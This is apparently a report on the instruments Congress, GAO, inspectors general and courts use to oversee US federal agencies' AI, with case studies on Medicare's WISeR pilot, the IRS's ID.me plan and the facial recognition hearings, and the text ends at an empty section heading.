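# Which Oversight Instruments Constrain Executive Branch Use of AI

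## What oversight of government AI means and how to tell whether it worked

Oversight of government AI means examining, and sometimes limiting, what public agencies do with artificial intelligence. In the United States, those agencies make up the executive branch, which consists of the president and the departments that carry out the law, including the military. Most overseers work outside it, in Congress, the courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Inspectors general (IGs) are watchdogs inside the departments who report to both their department's head and Congress. All of these overseers examine systems that others run, and they act through formal means, called oversight instruments here, that differ greatly in what they can force an agency to do.

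Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, began a pilot called WISeR in six states on January 1, 2026. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private technology companies handle the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim, though a human clinician must review every denial.

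Opponents of WISeR, Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot, have used many of the oversight tools available in the American system. In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO for a legal decision on the notice that announced the pilot. GAO's decision, covered in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, made a repeal vote possible. The repeal failed in the Senate along party lines on July 16, as Olsen reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). House members had asked congressional leaders to ban WISeR spending in a January letter posted by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). The House Appropriations Committee adopted a ban on June 9, but it was not yet law when National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) appeared three weeks later. The Electronic Frontier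 Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records and obtained about 1,000 pages. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) describes widespread delays and denials of care found in those records. The pilot was still running in November.

### Six instruments

| Instrument | Who can start it | What it can compel | Does it bind the agency? |
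|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member of Congress | Nothing; the agency chooses how fully to answer | No |
| Hearing | A committee chair, so in practice the majority party | Testimony and documents, if the committee issues a subpoena | Witnesses must appear; the program can carry on |
| GAO audit | Members and committees by request, Congress by law, or GAO's head | Access to agency records | No; GAO recommends |
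| IG review | The IG, often after a complaint or a request from Congress | The department's own records, and a formal reply (the management decision) | No; the department may disagree |
| Appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law | Majorities in both chambers, normally with the president's signature | An end to spending on a named purpose | Yes, usually for one fiscal year |
| Lawsuit | People, groups or states that the agency has harmed; for records, anyone who asked for them | Documents, or an order that suspends or cancels the agency's action | Yes, while the order stands |

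Congress can also write limits into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law, which binds the Pentagon without cutting its funds.

Binding instruments are also the hardest to start. The minority party cannot pass a rider by itself and seldom controls a hearing. It can write letters, as 31 House Democrats did when they asked CMS for WISeR's denial rates and turnaround times (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*). It can also request audits, and a senior minority senator was among those who requested two of GAO's recent AI reports. A binding instrument may still have only a small effect. EFF's lawsuit obtained documents that no letter had, but it did not end the pilot.

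### How agencies acquire AI

What an overseer can examine depends largely on how the agency obtained the system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI systems at four agencies. The most visible route is a new contract, because the agency has to put its requirements in writing and an auditor can later hold it to them. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, awarded one to a single vendor for software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. But VA leaders told GAO that awarding a new contract can take two years.

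Agencies in a hurry therefore add AI to a contract they already have. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, then found that the existing terms gave it no way to require testing after the award. Sometimes an agency gets AI it didn't ask for. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot. In such cases there may be no document in which an official decided to use AI, and so nothing obvious for a letter to request. The Pentagon can also use "other transaction" agreements, which fall largely outside federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed them with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. GAO has warned that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

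Some agencies build their own AI tools, but contractors are often involved. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, examined the roughly 1,600 uses whose origin agencies had disclosed. It found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of deployed systems and about half of those not yet deployed. An overseer who wants to know how a system works will therefore often be asking an agency about a contractor's product.

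### The rules that already apply

GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, along with ten executive branch bodies that have an oversight or advisory role (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The count overstates how much constraint exists, because some of the requirements concern scholarships and research institutes, and all ten bodies belong to the branch they are supposed to oversee. Officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes much of the AI guidance, declined to meet GAO's auditors for the study.

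The most useful rule for outsiders requires agencies to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of their AI systems. An executive order created the requirement in 2020, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate report on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), found that reported AI uses across 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282.

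Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, the newest government-wide total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the rise over 2024 as 105 percent, while Brookings puts it at 69 percent. The first figure uses the official 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. NASA's count alone rose by roughly 2,260 percent, to 425. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop, a trade news site, that the overall growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, as well as NASA's increase. The totals probably understate use, because the lists have gaps and errors and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk.

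OMB issued two memos on April 3, 2025 that tell agencies how to use and buy AI. The one on use, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), turns on the term "high-impact". AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, health or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify when AI plays that part, among them face matching by police, fraud detection in benefits, and the screening of job applicants. For a high-impact use the agency must:

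- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment and have someone who did not work on the system review it;
- monitor the system and train the staff who operate it;
- keep a human accountable, and offer the people affected a review or appeal where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to comply with the memo or stop using the AI. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, small pilots are exempt, and the memo does not cover national security systems.

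OMB's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) bars vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. It applies only to solicitations issued and contracts renewed 180 days or more after the memo's date. It does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI or AI that a contractor uses incidentally.

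Both memos are instructions from one part of the executive branch to the rest. OMB noted in the memo on use that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone whom a system wrongly flags will struggle to sue on that memo alone. A later administration can also replace it, as this one replaced a memo from 2024. An overseer can still use the memo, for example by writing to ask for the impact assessment that the agency should have on file.

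The Privacy Act of 1974 has a firmer footing because Congress enacted it and people can sue under it. It limits how agencies collect, use and disclose records about individuals, and it requires a public notice when an agency sets up or changes a system of such records. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy assessment before an agency builds or buys technology that handles identifiable information. Both laws apply whether or not the software counts as AI. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a plain record-matching database can fall outside the AI memos and still violate the Privacy Act. This is why the suits over record matching rely on that act. OMB's guidance adds little on privacy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges experts had identified.

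### Four levels of effect

We can compare oversight instruments by how far each got on a scale of four levels: disclosure, promise, changed practice and lasting change. To illustrate the levels, suppose a benefits department buys ClaimSort, a fictional program that scores disability claims for likely fraud and freezes payment on those with the highest scores.

Disclosure means that outsiders learn something they could not know before. For example, a department answers a senator's letter by confirming that ClaimSort has been scoring claims since March and that staff reversed a fifth of the freezes. A promise means that an official with authority over the system commits to a specific change, ideally with a date, so a general assurance such as "We take these concerns seriously" does not count. For example, the department's secretary tells a committee that from July a caseworker will review every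 freeze before it takes effect.

Showing that an oversight instrument changed practice requires evidence from the operation itself, not just the department's announcement. For example, an auditor might sample August cases and find that caseworkers reviewed the freezes and had the time and authority to overturn them. The change is lasting if it survives events that could have undone it, such as a new secretary, a new contract or the expiry of a court order. If caseworkers still review freezes three years later, after all of these events, the instrument has reached the top level, lasting change.

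An instrument can skip levels. A judge who suspends ClaimSort changes practice without first getting a promise, though an appeal may reverse the change. The levels also don't measure importance. Full disclosure about a system that affects millions of people may matter more than a permanent fix to a minor one.

### Three traps in judging success

An agency that changes its behavior after oversight may have been about to do so anyway. CMS wrote to four of the six WISeR contractors between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. EFF's lawsuit made those letters public in October, but it did not start the crackdown, because CMS had written to one contractor, Genzeon, by February 6 and EFF did not sue until March. Members of Congress had been contesting the pilot since before it began, so their pressure is a possible cause, though an agency would also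 pursue a backlog without prompting. The best check is what the agency had planned before the oversight began. If that is unknown, one can look at a similar agency that faced no pressure.

A change can also exist only on paper. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. Across the 2025 inventories, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. A missing entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing. VA filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which is better than leaving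 them blank, but those entries are self-reported and do not prove that the safeguards exist.

The hardest trap to spot is a tool that returns under another name or stays in use under a new classification. At the same deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which freed them from the required practices. That may have been correct, since a general office assistant is not obviously the basis for any decision about a person. Other cases look less innocent. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal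 hiring* (2026). Applicant screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the advice holds only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision. Outsiders can rarely see how much recruiters rely on a score.

Tracking a system by its function is safer than tracking it by name. Its function includes which records it uses, what decision it produces, and whom that decision affects. If the department cancels ClaimSort and then buys a "payment integrity service" that freezes the same claims based on a similar score, little has changed for the claimants. The public inventories are a weak guide to such replacements because many entries have no permanent identifier. Brookings had to match uses from one year to the next by agency and name, which fails when a system is renamed.

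## Letters from members of Congress

The public inventories leave out so much that a member of Congress who wants to know how an agency uses AI often has to ask. A letter is the easiest way to do that, because a single member can send one without a vote. Devin Judge-Lord and two colleagues coded more than 511,000 records of contact between members and agencies, and over 80 percent of those contacts were on behalf of constituents, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. But in an oversight letter, members instead ask how a program works or press the agency to change it.

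### From the member's office to the agency and back

A letter may have one signer or dozens. It usually contains numbered questions and a request for documents, and sometimes a demand to stop something. The senders set the deadline, which has no legal force. They generally publish the letter immediately, because much of the pressure it can create comes from publicity.

GAO's *Department of Justice* (2022) describes how the department handles these letters. The executive secretariat logs each letter, and the legislative affairs office usually asks the part of the department that knows the subject to draft a reply. Officials then review the draft for accuracy and for anything the department wants to keep confidential, such as details of an open investigation. The department's policy is to reply to every request, but a reply may do no more than explain why it can't provide the information. Under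 2023 guidelines, which GAO checked in 2024, the department allows about 5 weeks when the legislative affairs office answers alone and up to 21 weeks when several parts of the department contribute and two senior offices review the draft.

### Why a chair's letter carries more weight

A committee chair can usually follow an ignored letter with a subpoena, but other members cannot. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, concluded in *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (May 1, 2017) that only the two chambers, their committees and the committees' chairs can conduct oversight. This excludes ranking members, the senior minority members on each committee. Under the opinion, an agency has a constitutional duty to seek a compromise over information a chair requests, but it "may respond at its discretion" to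 other members. The office described a general policy of giving those members only what the public could already get.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, made the sharpest objection, writing to President Trump that the opinion "completely misses the mark". He then announced in the Senate that he would oppose any fast-track vote on the nominee to lead the Office of Legal Counsel until the nominee answered his questions about the opinion (Congressional Record, 2017). On July 20 the White House told Grassley that it would respect every member's right to request information, regardless of party.

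A second opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019), took a softer tone, saying that agencies should give individual members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration" and often give them more than the public could get. But it kept the legal distinction between individual members and committees, and said agencies could decline requests that were too burdensome, sought confidential information, or would delay replies to committees. Agencies have since applied the distinction beyond letters. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that, according to what GAO's general counsel told staff, some agencies refused to cooperate with GAO audits in 2025 because a ranking member had requested them.

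One statute does help minority members. Since 1928, Section 2954 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code has required agencies to provide information requested by seven members of the House oversight committee or five members of its Senate counterpart. Arnold & Porter's *Democrats Invoke Rare Rule to Demand Epstein Files* (2025) describes it as a way around the chair's control of subpoenas. The statute contains no enforcement procedure, so its value depends on whether members can sue to enforce it.

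House Democrats sued after the General Services Administration withheld records about a Trump hotel deal, and a lower court let their case go forward. The Biden administration appealed, arguing that such suits would replace negotiation between the branches with immediate litigation, according to WSVN's *Supreme Court drops case concerning Trump hotel records*. By then the agency had handed over most of the documents. The Supreme Court took the case in May 2023, but it became moot, and the justices vacated the judgment and ordered the case dismissed, according to Justia's *Carnahan v. Maloney* (2023). They did not decide whether members of Congress can bring such suits.

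Senate Democrats used the statute again on July 29, 2025, to demand the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. The department replied that it was still evaluating whether it could provide documents, and by August 20 it had sent none, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego, Homeland Security Democrats Demand DOJ Compliance on Release of Epstein Files* (2025). Senators who used the statute to request an AI contract could face the same stalling.

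### How often agencies answer

No reliable government-wide response rate exists. GAO could not calculate one for the Justice Department because the department would not supply data on pending letters. The FBI, which kept better records, closed 194 oversight letters between November 2020 and June 2022, 182 of them with a formal reply, in an average of two and a half months. The resulting 94 percent reply rate excludes letters that were still open, and the FBI was drafting another 27 replies in May 2022. GAO did not judge whether the replies answered the questions. For priority letters logged across the whole department in early 2023, response times ranged from 49 to 523 days.

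A committee chair can expect a much faster response than a private citizen. In January 2011 Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked 107 agencies for their logs of requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that gives anyone access to many government records. That May, two researchers sent 132 agencies a nearly identical request as private citizens. *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization* (Wood and Lewis 2017) reports that agencies took 29 days on average to answer Issa and 96 to answer the researchers. The real gap is probably smaller, because the 96-day average counts every agency that never answered as having taken a year, while Issa's average covers only 94 of his 107 agencies. Issa's request was also easy to answer because the logs already existed, and a letter about how an algorithm reaches decisions would take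 more work.

Party also affects how agencies respond to ordinary members. *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* examined more than 24,000 requests to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2014 and found that agencies put the majority party's policy requests first. When presidents installed more political appointees in an agency, it became less responsive to Congress overall, and especially to members outside the president's party. Representative Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, told ProPublica that he got answers to his immigration questions under President Biden. In January 2025 he wrote to the Trump administration about citizens whom immigration agents had stopped, and had heard nothing ten weeks later. At least a dozen members of Congress, all Democrats, had written to the administration about such cases, and none had received an answer. Republicans had complained that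 the Biden administration answered immigration questions only under subpoena.

### The IRS and ID.me

The clearest success for letters about AI concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In November 2021 the IRS announced a new sign-in process for its online services, which would become mandatory in summer 2022, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS backs away from facial recognition*. A private company, ID.me, would check each person's identity by using facial recognition to compare a selfie with an identity document. The plan collapsed within days of the first letters:

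- On Thursday, February 3, 2022, senators sent the IRS three letters. Republicans on the Finance Committee objected to the arrangement, as Thomson Reuters' *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won’t use Facial Recognition* describes. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote separately. Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, asked the IRS to stop collecting biometric data altogether.
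- By Monday, February 7, four House Democrats had asked the IRS to halt the plan and consult more widely, according to EPIC's *Members of Congress Call-On IRS to Reverse Facial Recognition Plans* (2022). That day Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Finance Committee, urged the agency to use Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service. He shared his letter with CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.
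- Later on February 7, the IRS (2022) announced that it would move away from facial recognition by an outside company over the coming weeks.
- On February 21, the IRS opened a way to register through a live video interview, with no biometric data.

Wyden tweeted that the IRS was changing course "as I requested earlier today" (Common Dreams, *Fighting Back Works*, 2022), but his letter cannot have been the only cause. IRS officials had already told lawmakers in a meeting that they were considering an option without facial recognition, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security. Digital rights campaigners were also pressing the agency, and Wyden's own statement, reproduced in Procedurally Taxing's *Facial Recognition Is No Longer Coming* (2022), credited the Treasury Department, the IRS's parent, with ordering the change. Outside pressure very probably changed the outcome,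 because the IRS had announced in November that it planned to make ID.me compulsory. The record does not show how much of the change was due to the letters rather than to campaigners or the press.

The IRS also conceded less than the headlines suggested. It kept ID.me's selfie check as an option, but required that images be deleted and promised to erase the biometric data already collected. It planned to add Login.gov after the filing deadline, once the service met the agency's standards for security and scale. The case therefore reached the third level of effect, changed practice, because people could open an account without a face scan, and anyone could check this by trying. The February announcements do not establish whether the change lasted.

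### Why other letters failed

Letters from House Democrats did not stop WISeR, Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. The section on choosing instruments covers letters about Mobile Fortify, the facial recognition app used by immigration agents.

| | IRS and ID.me, 2022 | WISeR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote | Both parties, including the chair of the committee that oversees the IRS | House Democrats, then in the minority |
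| What the public saw | A demand for a selfie | A delay or denial, with the software out of sight |
| Substitute | A video interview, ready in two weeks | Paying claims without the new approval step, as before |
| Cost of giving way | Dropping a requirement before it took effect | Ending a running program and its expected savings |

The factor in the last row probably explains more than the one above it. WISeR also had an easy substitute, but using it would have meant abandoning the agency's own policy. The IRS only needed another way to identify people, and a fight during tax filing season would have been damaging.

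Majority support also mattered, and it is hardest to get when the president's party runs Congress. House committees sent roughly three times as many letters overseeing the executive branch in 2019 and 2020, when the Democratic majority faced a Republican president, as in 2021 and 2022, when the president was a Democrat, according to *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023). Part of the gap arose because the pandemic pushed committees from hearings to letters. Wyden's letter to an agency run by his own party was therefore a stronger signal than another letter from the opposition. But signatures from both parties don't guarantee an answer. Five Democratic senators accused the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) of ignoring letters from Democrats and Republicans, according to E&E News' *Senate Democrats accuse FEMA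 of obstructing Congress*.

An agency can also reply to a letter without answering its questions. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the agency that runs WISeR, sent a single letter in response to ten inquiries containing 123 questions and document requests, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Slam Anemic Responses to Oversight Requests* (2026). The complaint came from the members who sent the inquiries and centered on program cuts, not AI. But a department that tracks only whether it replied could count all ten inquiries as answered.

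### Writing a letter that others can use

Because the agency may never give a useful answer, it makes sense to write for the auditor or judge who may read the exchange later. Suppose a senator wants to know about ClaimSort, the fictional program that freezes disability payments. "Is ClaimSort fair?" invites a paragraph about the department's commitment to fairness. These questions are harder to evade:

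- On what date did ClaimSort first freeze a payment, and under which contract?
- How many payments has it frozen each month, and how many of those did staff release?
- Please send the impact assessment and independent review that OMB's April 2025 memo requires. If either does not exist, please say so.
- Which Privacy Act notice covers the records that ClaimSort uses?
- If you withhold a document, please identify it and give the reason.

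An auditor can compare monthly figures with the case files. If the department admits that it never published a privacy notice, that can support a lawsuit under the Privacy Act. A missing impact assessment is less useful in court, because the OMB memo gives the public no rights, but an inspector general can still ask why the department ignored the memo. The last question forces the department to give a reason for refusing, which the senator can then try to address. If the reason is burden, the senator can ask for one month of data. If it is confidentiality, the senator can offer to read the document privately. An appeals court held in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* that showing an exempt record to one member does not require an agency to release it to everyone. However, a document read privately does little to help an outside plaintiff.

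It also helps to limit the letter to questions one office can answer and to file a FOIA request the same day for the documents it seeks. FOIA requires a decision within 20 business days, and a requester can sue if the agency doesn't comply. FOIA covers only existing records, so the letter is still needed for explanations. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse turned to FOIA after the Justice Department left dozens of his requests unanswered, according to a 2026 letter posted by Capitol Releases.

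An agency's failure to answer a letter can be useful evidence if the sender has kept a dated record of it. The senators who complained about FEMA took the matter to the Homeland Security inspector general. Members can also write to an inspector general first, as senators did in 2024 about facial recognition at airport checkpoints and others did about location data that agencies had bought. Whitehouse argued that the Senate should not confirm a new attorney general until the department answered. The House Democrats who had 123 questions sent their complaint the day before the health secretary was due at their committee's budget hearing, where they could ask him in person.

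## Hearings and subpoenas

At a hearing, an official has to answer questions in person and in public, and members can follow up on vague replies. An official answering a letter can take months and leave out the awkward parts. A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party controls both tools, so whether a committee holds a hearing on an AI system depends first on who runs the committee.

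### Who decides whether to hold a hearing

A 1946 law directs committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*. Nobody can force them to do so. Normally only the chair can call a hearing, though many chairs will if enough majority members ask, according to legal scholar Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018). Minority members can question witnesses, and in the House they can call some of their own, but they have no formal right to hold a hearing or issue a subpoena.

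Chairs use this discretion freely. During the Iraq War, Republican chairs turned down nearly every Democratic request for a formal inquiry, Kriner and Schickler write in *Investigating the President* (2014). Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat, complained in 2005 that the House Armed Services Committee had heard five hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, while the House had spent 140 hours on whether President Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list.

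McGrath (2012), in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, counted the days that 40 standing committees spent on oversight hearings between 1947 and 2006, and measured how far each committee's median member stood from the president on a left-right scale. That distance increased hearings only when the opposing party ran the committee. Moving a House committee from 0.4 to 0.8 on the scale then raised its expected total from 25 hearing days a year to 39. McGrath used the president's position as a stand-in for the agency's, so the study can't show whether a particular agency's conduct prompted a hearing. Its data also end long before most government use of AI. Still, the study gives a reason to expect few hearings on a president's AI programs while the same party runs Congress.

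*Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath 2016) found an exception, which is that committees also use periods of one-party control to revisit policies left over from a past president of the other party. An AI system that began under the previous administration may therefore get a hearing when a newer one would not.

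### From invitation to contempt

The committee usually starts by inviting the agency to send a witness, and the two sides negotiate over who will come. When the hearing concerns software, the choice matters because a political appointee can commit the department to a change but may not know how the system works, while the person who does know may work for the contractor. The agency submits written testimony in advance, after the White House budget office has cleared it. Members then take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each in the House, which leaves little time to pursue a technical answer. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) found that members participate in only about a quarter of their committees' hearings.

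The chair can put witnesses under oath. Even without an oath, a witness who knowingly makes a false statement on a material issue to a committee quorum can face prosecution. The threat of prosecution doesn't help when a witness doesn't know the answer or promises to send it later. (The section on inspector general reviews covers testimony that the homeland security inspector general contradicted.) After the hearing, members send written "questions for the record". The agency can delay or evade these much as it can a letter, unless the chair is prepared to issue a subpoena.

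Courts let congressional committees investigate broadly as long as the inquiry could help Congress legislate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Senate investigation even though the Senate had described its purpose only vaguely. A committee that wants an agency's AI contract or a system's test results can easily meet this standard, because Congress defines the agency's powers and funds the program.

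Enforcement is much harder. If a witness defies a subpoena, Feinstein describes three routes to holding the witness in contempt, and each has a weakness when the witness works for a sitting administration:

- A chamber can punish the witness itself, under its inherent contempt power. Neither chamber has done this since the 1930s.
- A chamber can refer the witness for criminal prosecution. The prosecutor works for the Justice Department, which does not prosecute officials who withhold information because the president has claimed executive privilege, the right to keep some internal communications confidential.
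- The Senate can sue under a civil contempt statute, but the statute does not cover officials who refuse on the government's behalf. The House has to authorize a lawsuit of its own.

A lawsuit to enforce a subpoena can outlast the administration. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and sued that August. He testified in June 2021, behind closed doors, after President Trump had left office.

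Even without a lawsuit, a determined agency can use up most of a committee's time. In 2019 the House Oversight Committee began investigating misconduct by border agents in a Facebook group. According to Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, the Democratic majority had to fight the administration for witnesses and unredacted records, and released its findings more than two years later. The committee found that the border agency had known about the misconduct for years. The case did not involve AI, but with a similar delay, an agency could replace an AI system before anyone outside sees the records.

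### Do hearings change what agencies do?

Feinstein studied whether a hearing affected the chance that a complaint about an agency would recur, using 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012. These were criticisms of agencies in inspector general reports, GAO lists of top challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year, and whether the same kind of complaint about the same agency came up again in the following year. Committees don't choose their subjects at random, so the study paired each infraction that got a hearing with a similar one that didn't. Both came from the same two-year Congress and subject area, and they were close on nine other factors, including press attention.

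Complaints recurred 33.3 percent of the time after a hearing and 40.9 percent of the time without one, a relative drop of 18.5 percent. Hearings seemed to work about as well when one party controlled both branches as when control was split, so the partisan problem that McGrath measured mostly affects whether a hearing takes place and has less effect on what it achieves.

This is good evidence that hearings have real effects, but it is weaker evidence about hearings on technology. When Feinstein split the complaints into seven broad topics, civil rights and liberties was the only one where the effect was not statistically significant even by a lenient test. Many disputes over government AI would fall into that category. The study also measures whether critics repeated a complaint, which is not quite the same as whether the agency fixed the problem, so renaming a disputed system might count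 as a success. Feinstein acknowledges that the matching leaves out some differences between the cases, such as how much an issue matters to donors.

One of Feinstein's examples involves a large government database. After faulty Firestone tires killed more than 100 people, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for spotting vehicle defects by mid-2002. At a February 2002 hearing, members of a House subcommittee criticized the agency's delays. The agency finished the first phase nine months after the hearing, and two years later it issued the first recall based on the system's data. Members also criticized the agency at the hearing for missing the deadline for a rule on tire pressure warnings. That rule was still unfinished in September 2004, after a court had thrown out the agency's first version. The Transportation Department's inspector general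 had criticized both delays a month before the hearing, so Congress may not deserve all the credit for the defect system.

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) uses a cleaner measure of performance, the share of an agency's payments that it should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Both parties want that share to fall. Using data from fiscal years 2000 to 2021, the paper compares agencies before and after their officials testified about improper payments, and with agencies whose officials had not testified. An agency's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points in each year after a hearing, and an individual program's rate fell by about 0.17 points. These improvements were small, since the average program's rate was 5.9 percent in 2021. An alternative estimate put the average drop at 1.5 points, while another, meant to avoid a known bias in this type of comparison,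 found no substantial effect.

They also found that measured rates rose in the year of the hearing, probably because agencies started looking harder for errors. The same could happen with AI. If a committee held a hearing on the fictional ClaimSort program and asked how often staff reverse its payment freezes, a higher reversal rate the next year might mean that the software had got worse or that caseworkers had begun to check it properly. The committee would need several years of figures, and some idea of how staff check the software, to tell the difference.

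Hearings may also put pressure on the president. Kriner and Schickler identified 3,507 hearings on alleged executive misconduct between 1953 and 2006 and compared them with monthly approval ratings. Increasing such hearings from zero to 20 days in a month cut the president's approval by about 2.5 points. In an experiment with 1,167 people, approval of President Obama fell by 8 points among those who read that a Democratic Senate committee was investigating an alleged abuse of regulatory power. It barely changed among those who read the same charge attributed to "some political observers".

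That gives a White House a reason to avoid investigations, but probably not to worry about the average AI hearing. Routine oversight hearings, which did not allege misconduct, had no detectable effect on presidential approval, and a general discussion of algorithmic bias looks more like one of those than like Watergate. The study did not measure what agencies did afterwards.

Members can instead contact an agency privately. *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (Lowande 2018) used the correspondence logs of 16 agencies and the change from President Bush to President Obama to test whether members contacted agencies more when their politics diverged, and found that they did not. The logs held about 50,000 contacts from 2007 to 2011, according to Lowande's own summary on LegBranch, also titled *Who polices the administrative state?* (2018). A typical increase in political distance changed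 the chance of a contact by roughly zero, and by at most 0.7 percent. Committee seats and poor program performance mattered more. Lowande suspects that members have less reason to grandstand when nobody is watching.

For technology, the finding suggests that a quiet inquiry about a faulty system may be possible even when party divisions block a hearing. It doesn't show that agencies respond well, though there is some evidence that they sometimes do. *Legislators as Lobbyists* found that the Labor Department was more likely to reverse its decisions when legislators asked it to. Such a request could help one person whose payment a program has wrongly frozen, but it would not necessarily fix the program.

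### The facial recognition hearings of 2019 and 2020

The House Oversight Committee had an unusually good chance to act on government use of facial recognition in 2019. Democrats held the House under a Republican president, which gave them a reason to investigate, and the two parties largely agreed on the issue. At the first hearing, on May 22, 2019, researchers and civil liberties lawyers described higher error rates for women and people with darker skin, and the risk of mass surveillance. The committee's Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, and its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, both wanted limits on the technology.

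At the second hearing, on June 4, the committee questioned officials from the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints. GAO's witness said one FBI unit could search more than 641 million photos, and the bureau had fully carried out only one of six recommendations GAO had made in 2016. After Cummings died that October, Carolyn Maloney became chair. She held a third hearing, on commercial uses, on January 15, 2020, and said the committee would soon take up a bill.

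Members of both chambers proposed legislation on facial recognition, including a moratorium on federal use, but none of it became law. Meanwhile, agencies kept using the technology. GAO reported in August 2021 that 18 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had used facial recognition in fiscal year 2020 and that 10 planned to expand their use by 2023. TSA went from testing face matching to using it at airports across the country.

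The hearings produced disclosure, the first level of effect, but nothing beyond it except a promise from the committee's own chair. The disclosure was also incomplete. Three days after the third hearing, the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the internet, was supplying its face search app to hundreds of law enforcement agencies.

Bad luck explains some of this. The committee lost its chair, and the pandemic took over Congress's agenda within weeks of the third hearing. But the hearings themselves also fell short because members were alarmed by the technology but did not agree on whether to ban it, pause it, or require a warrant. In the tire case, Congress had already passed a law with a deadline, so the subcommittee could ask why the agency had missed it. No comparable law on facial recognition existed, so an official could describe the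 agency's safeguards and go on as before.

### The Veterans Affairs hearing of September 2025

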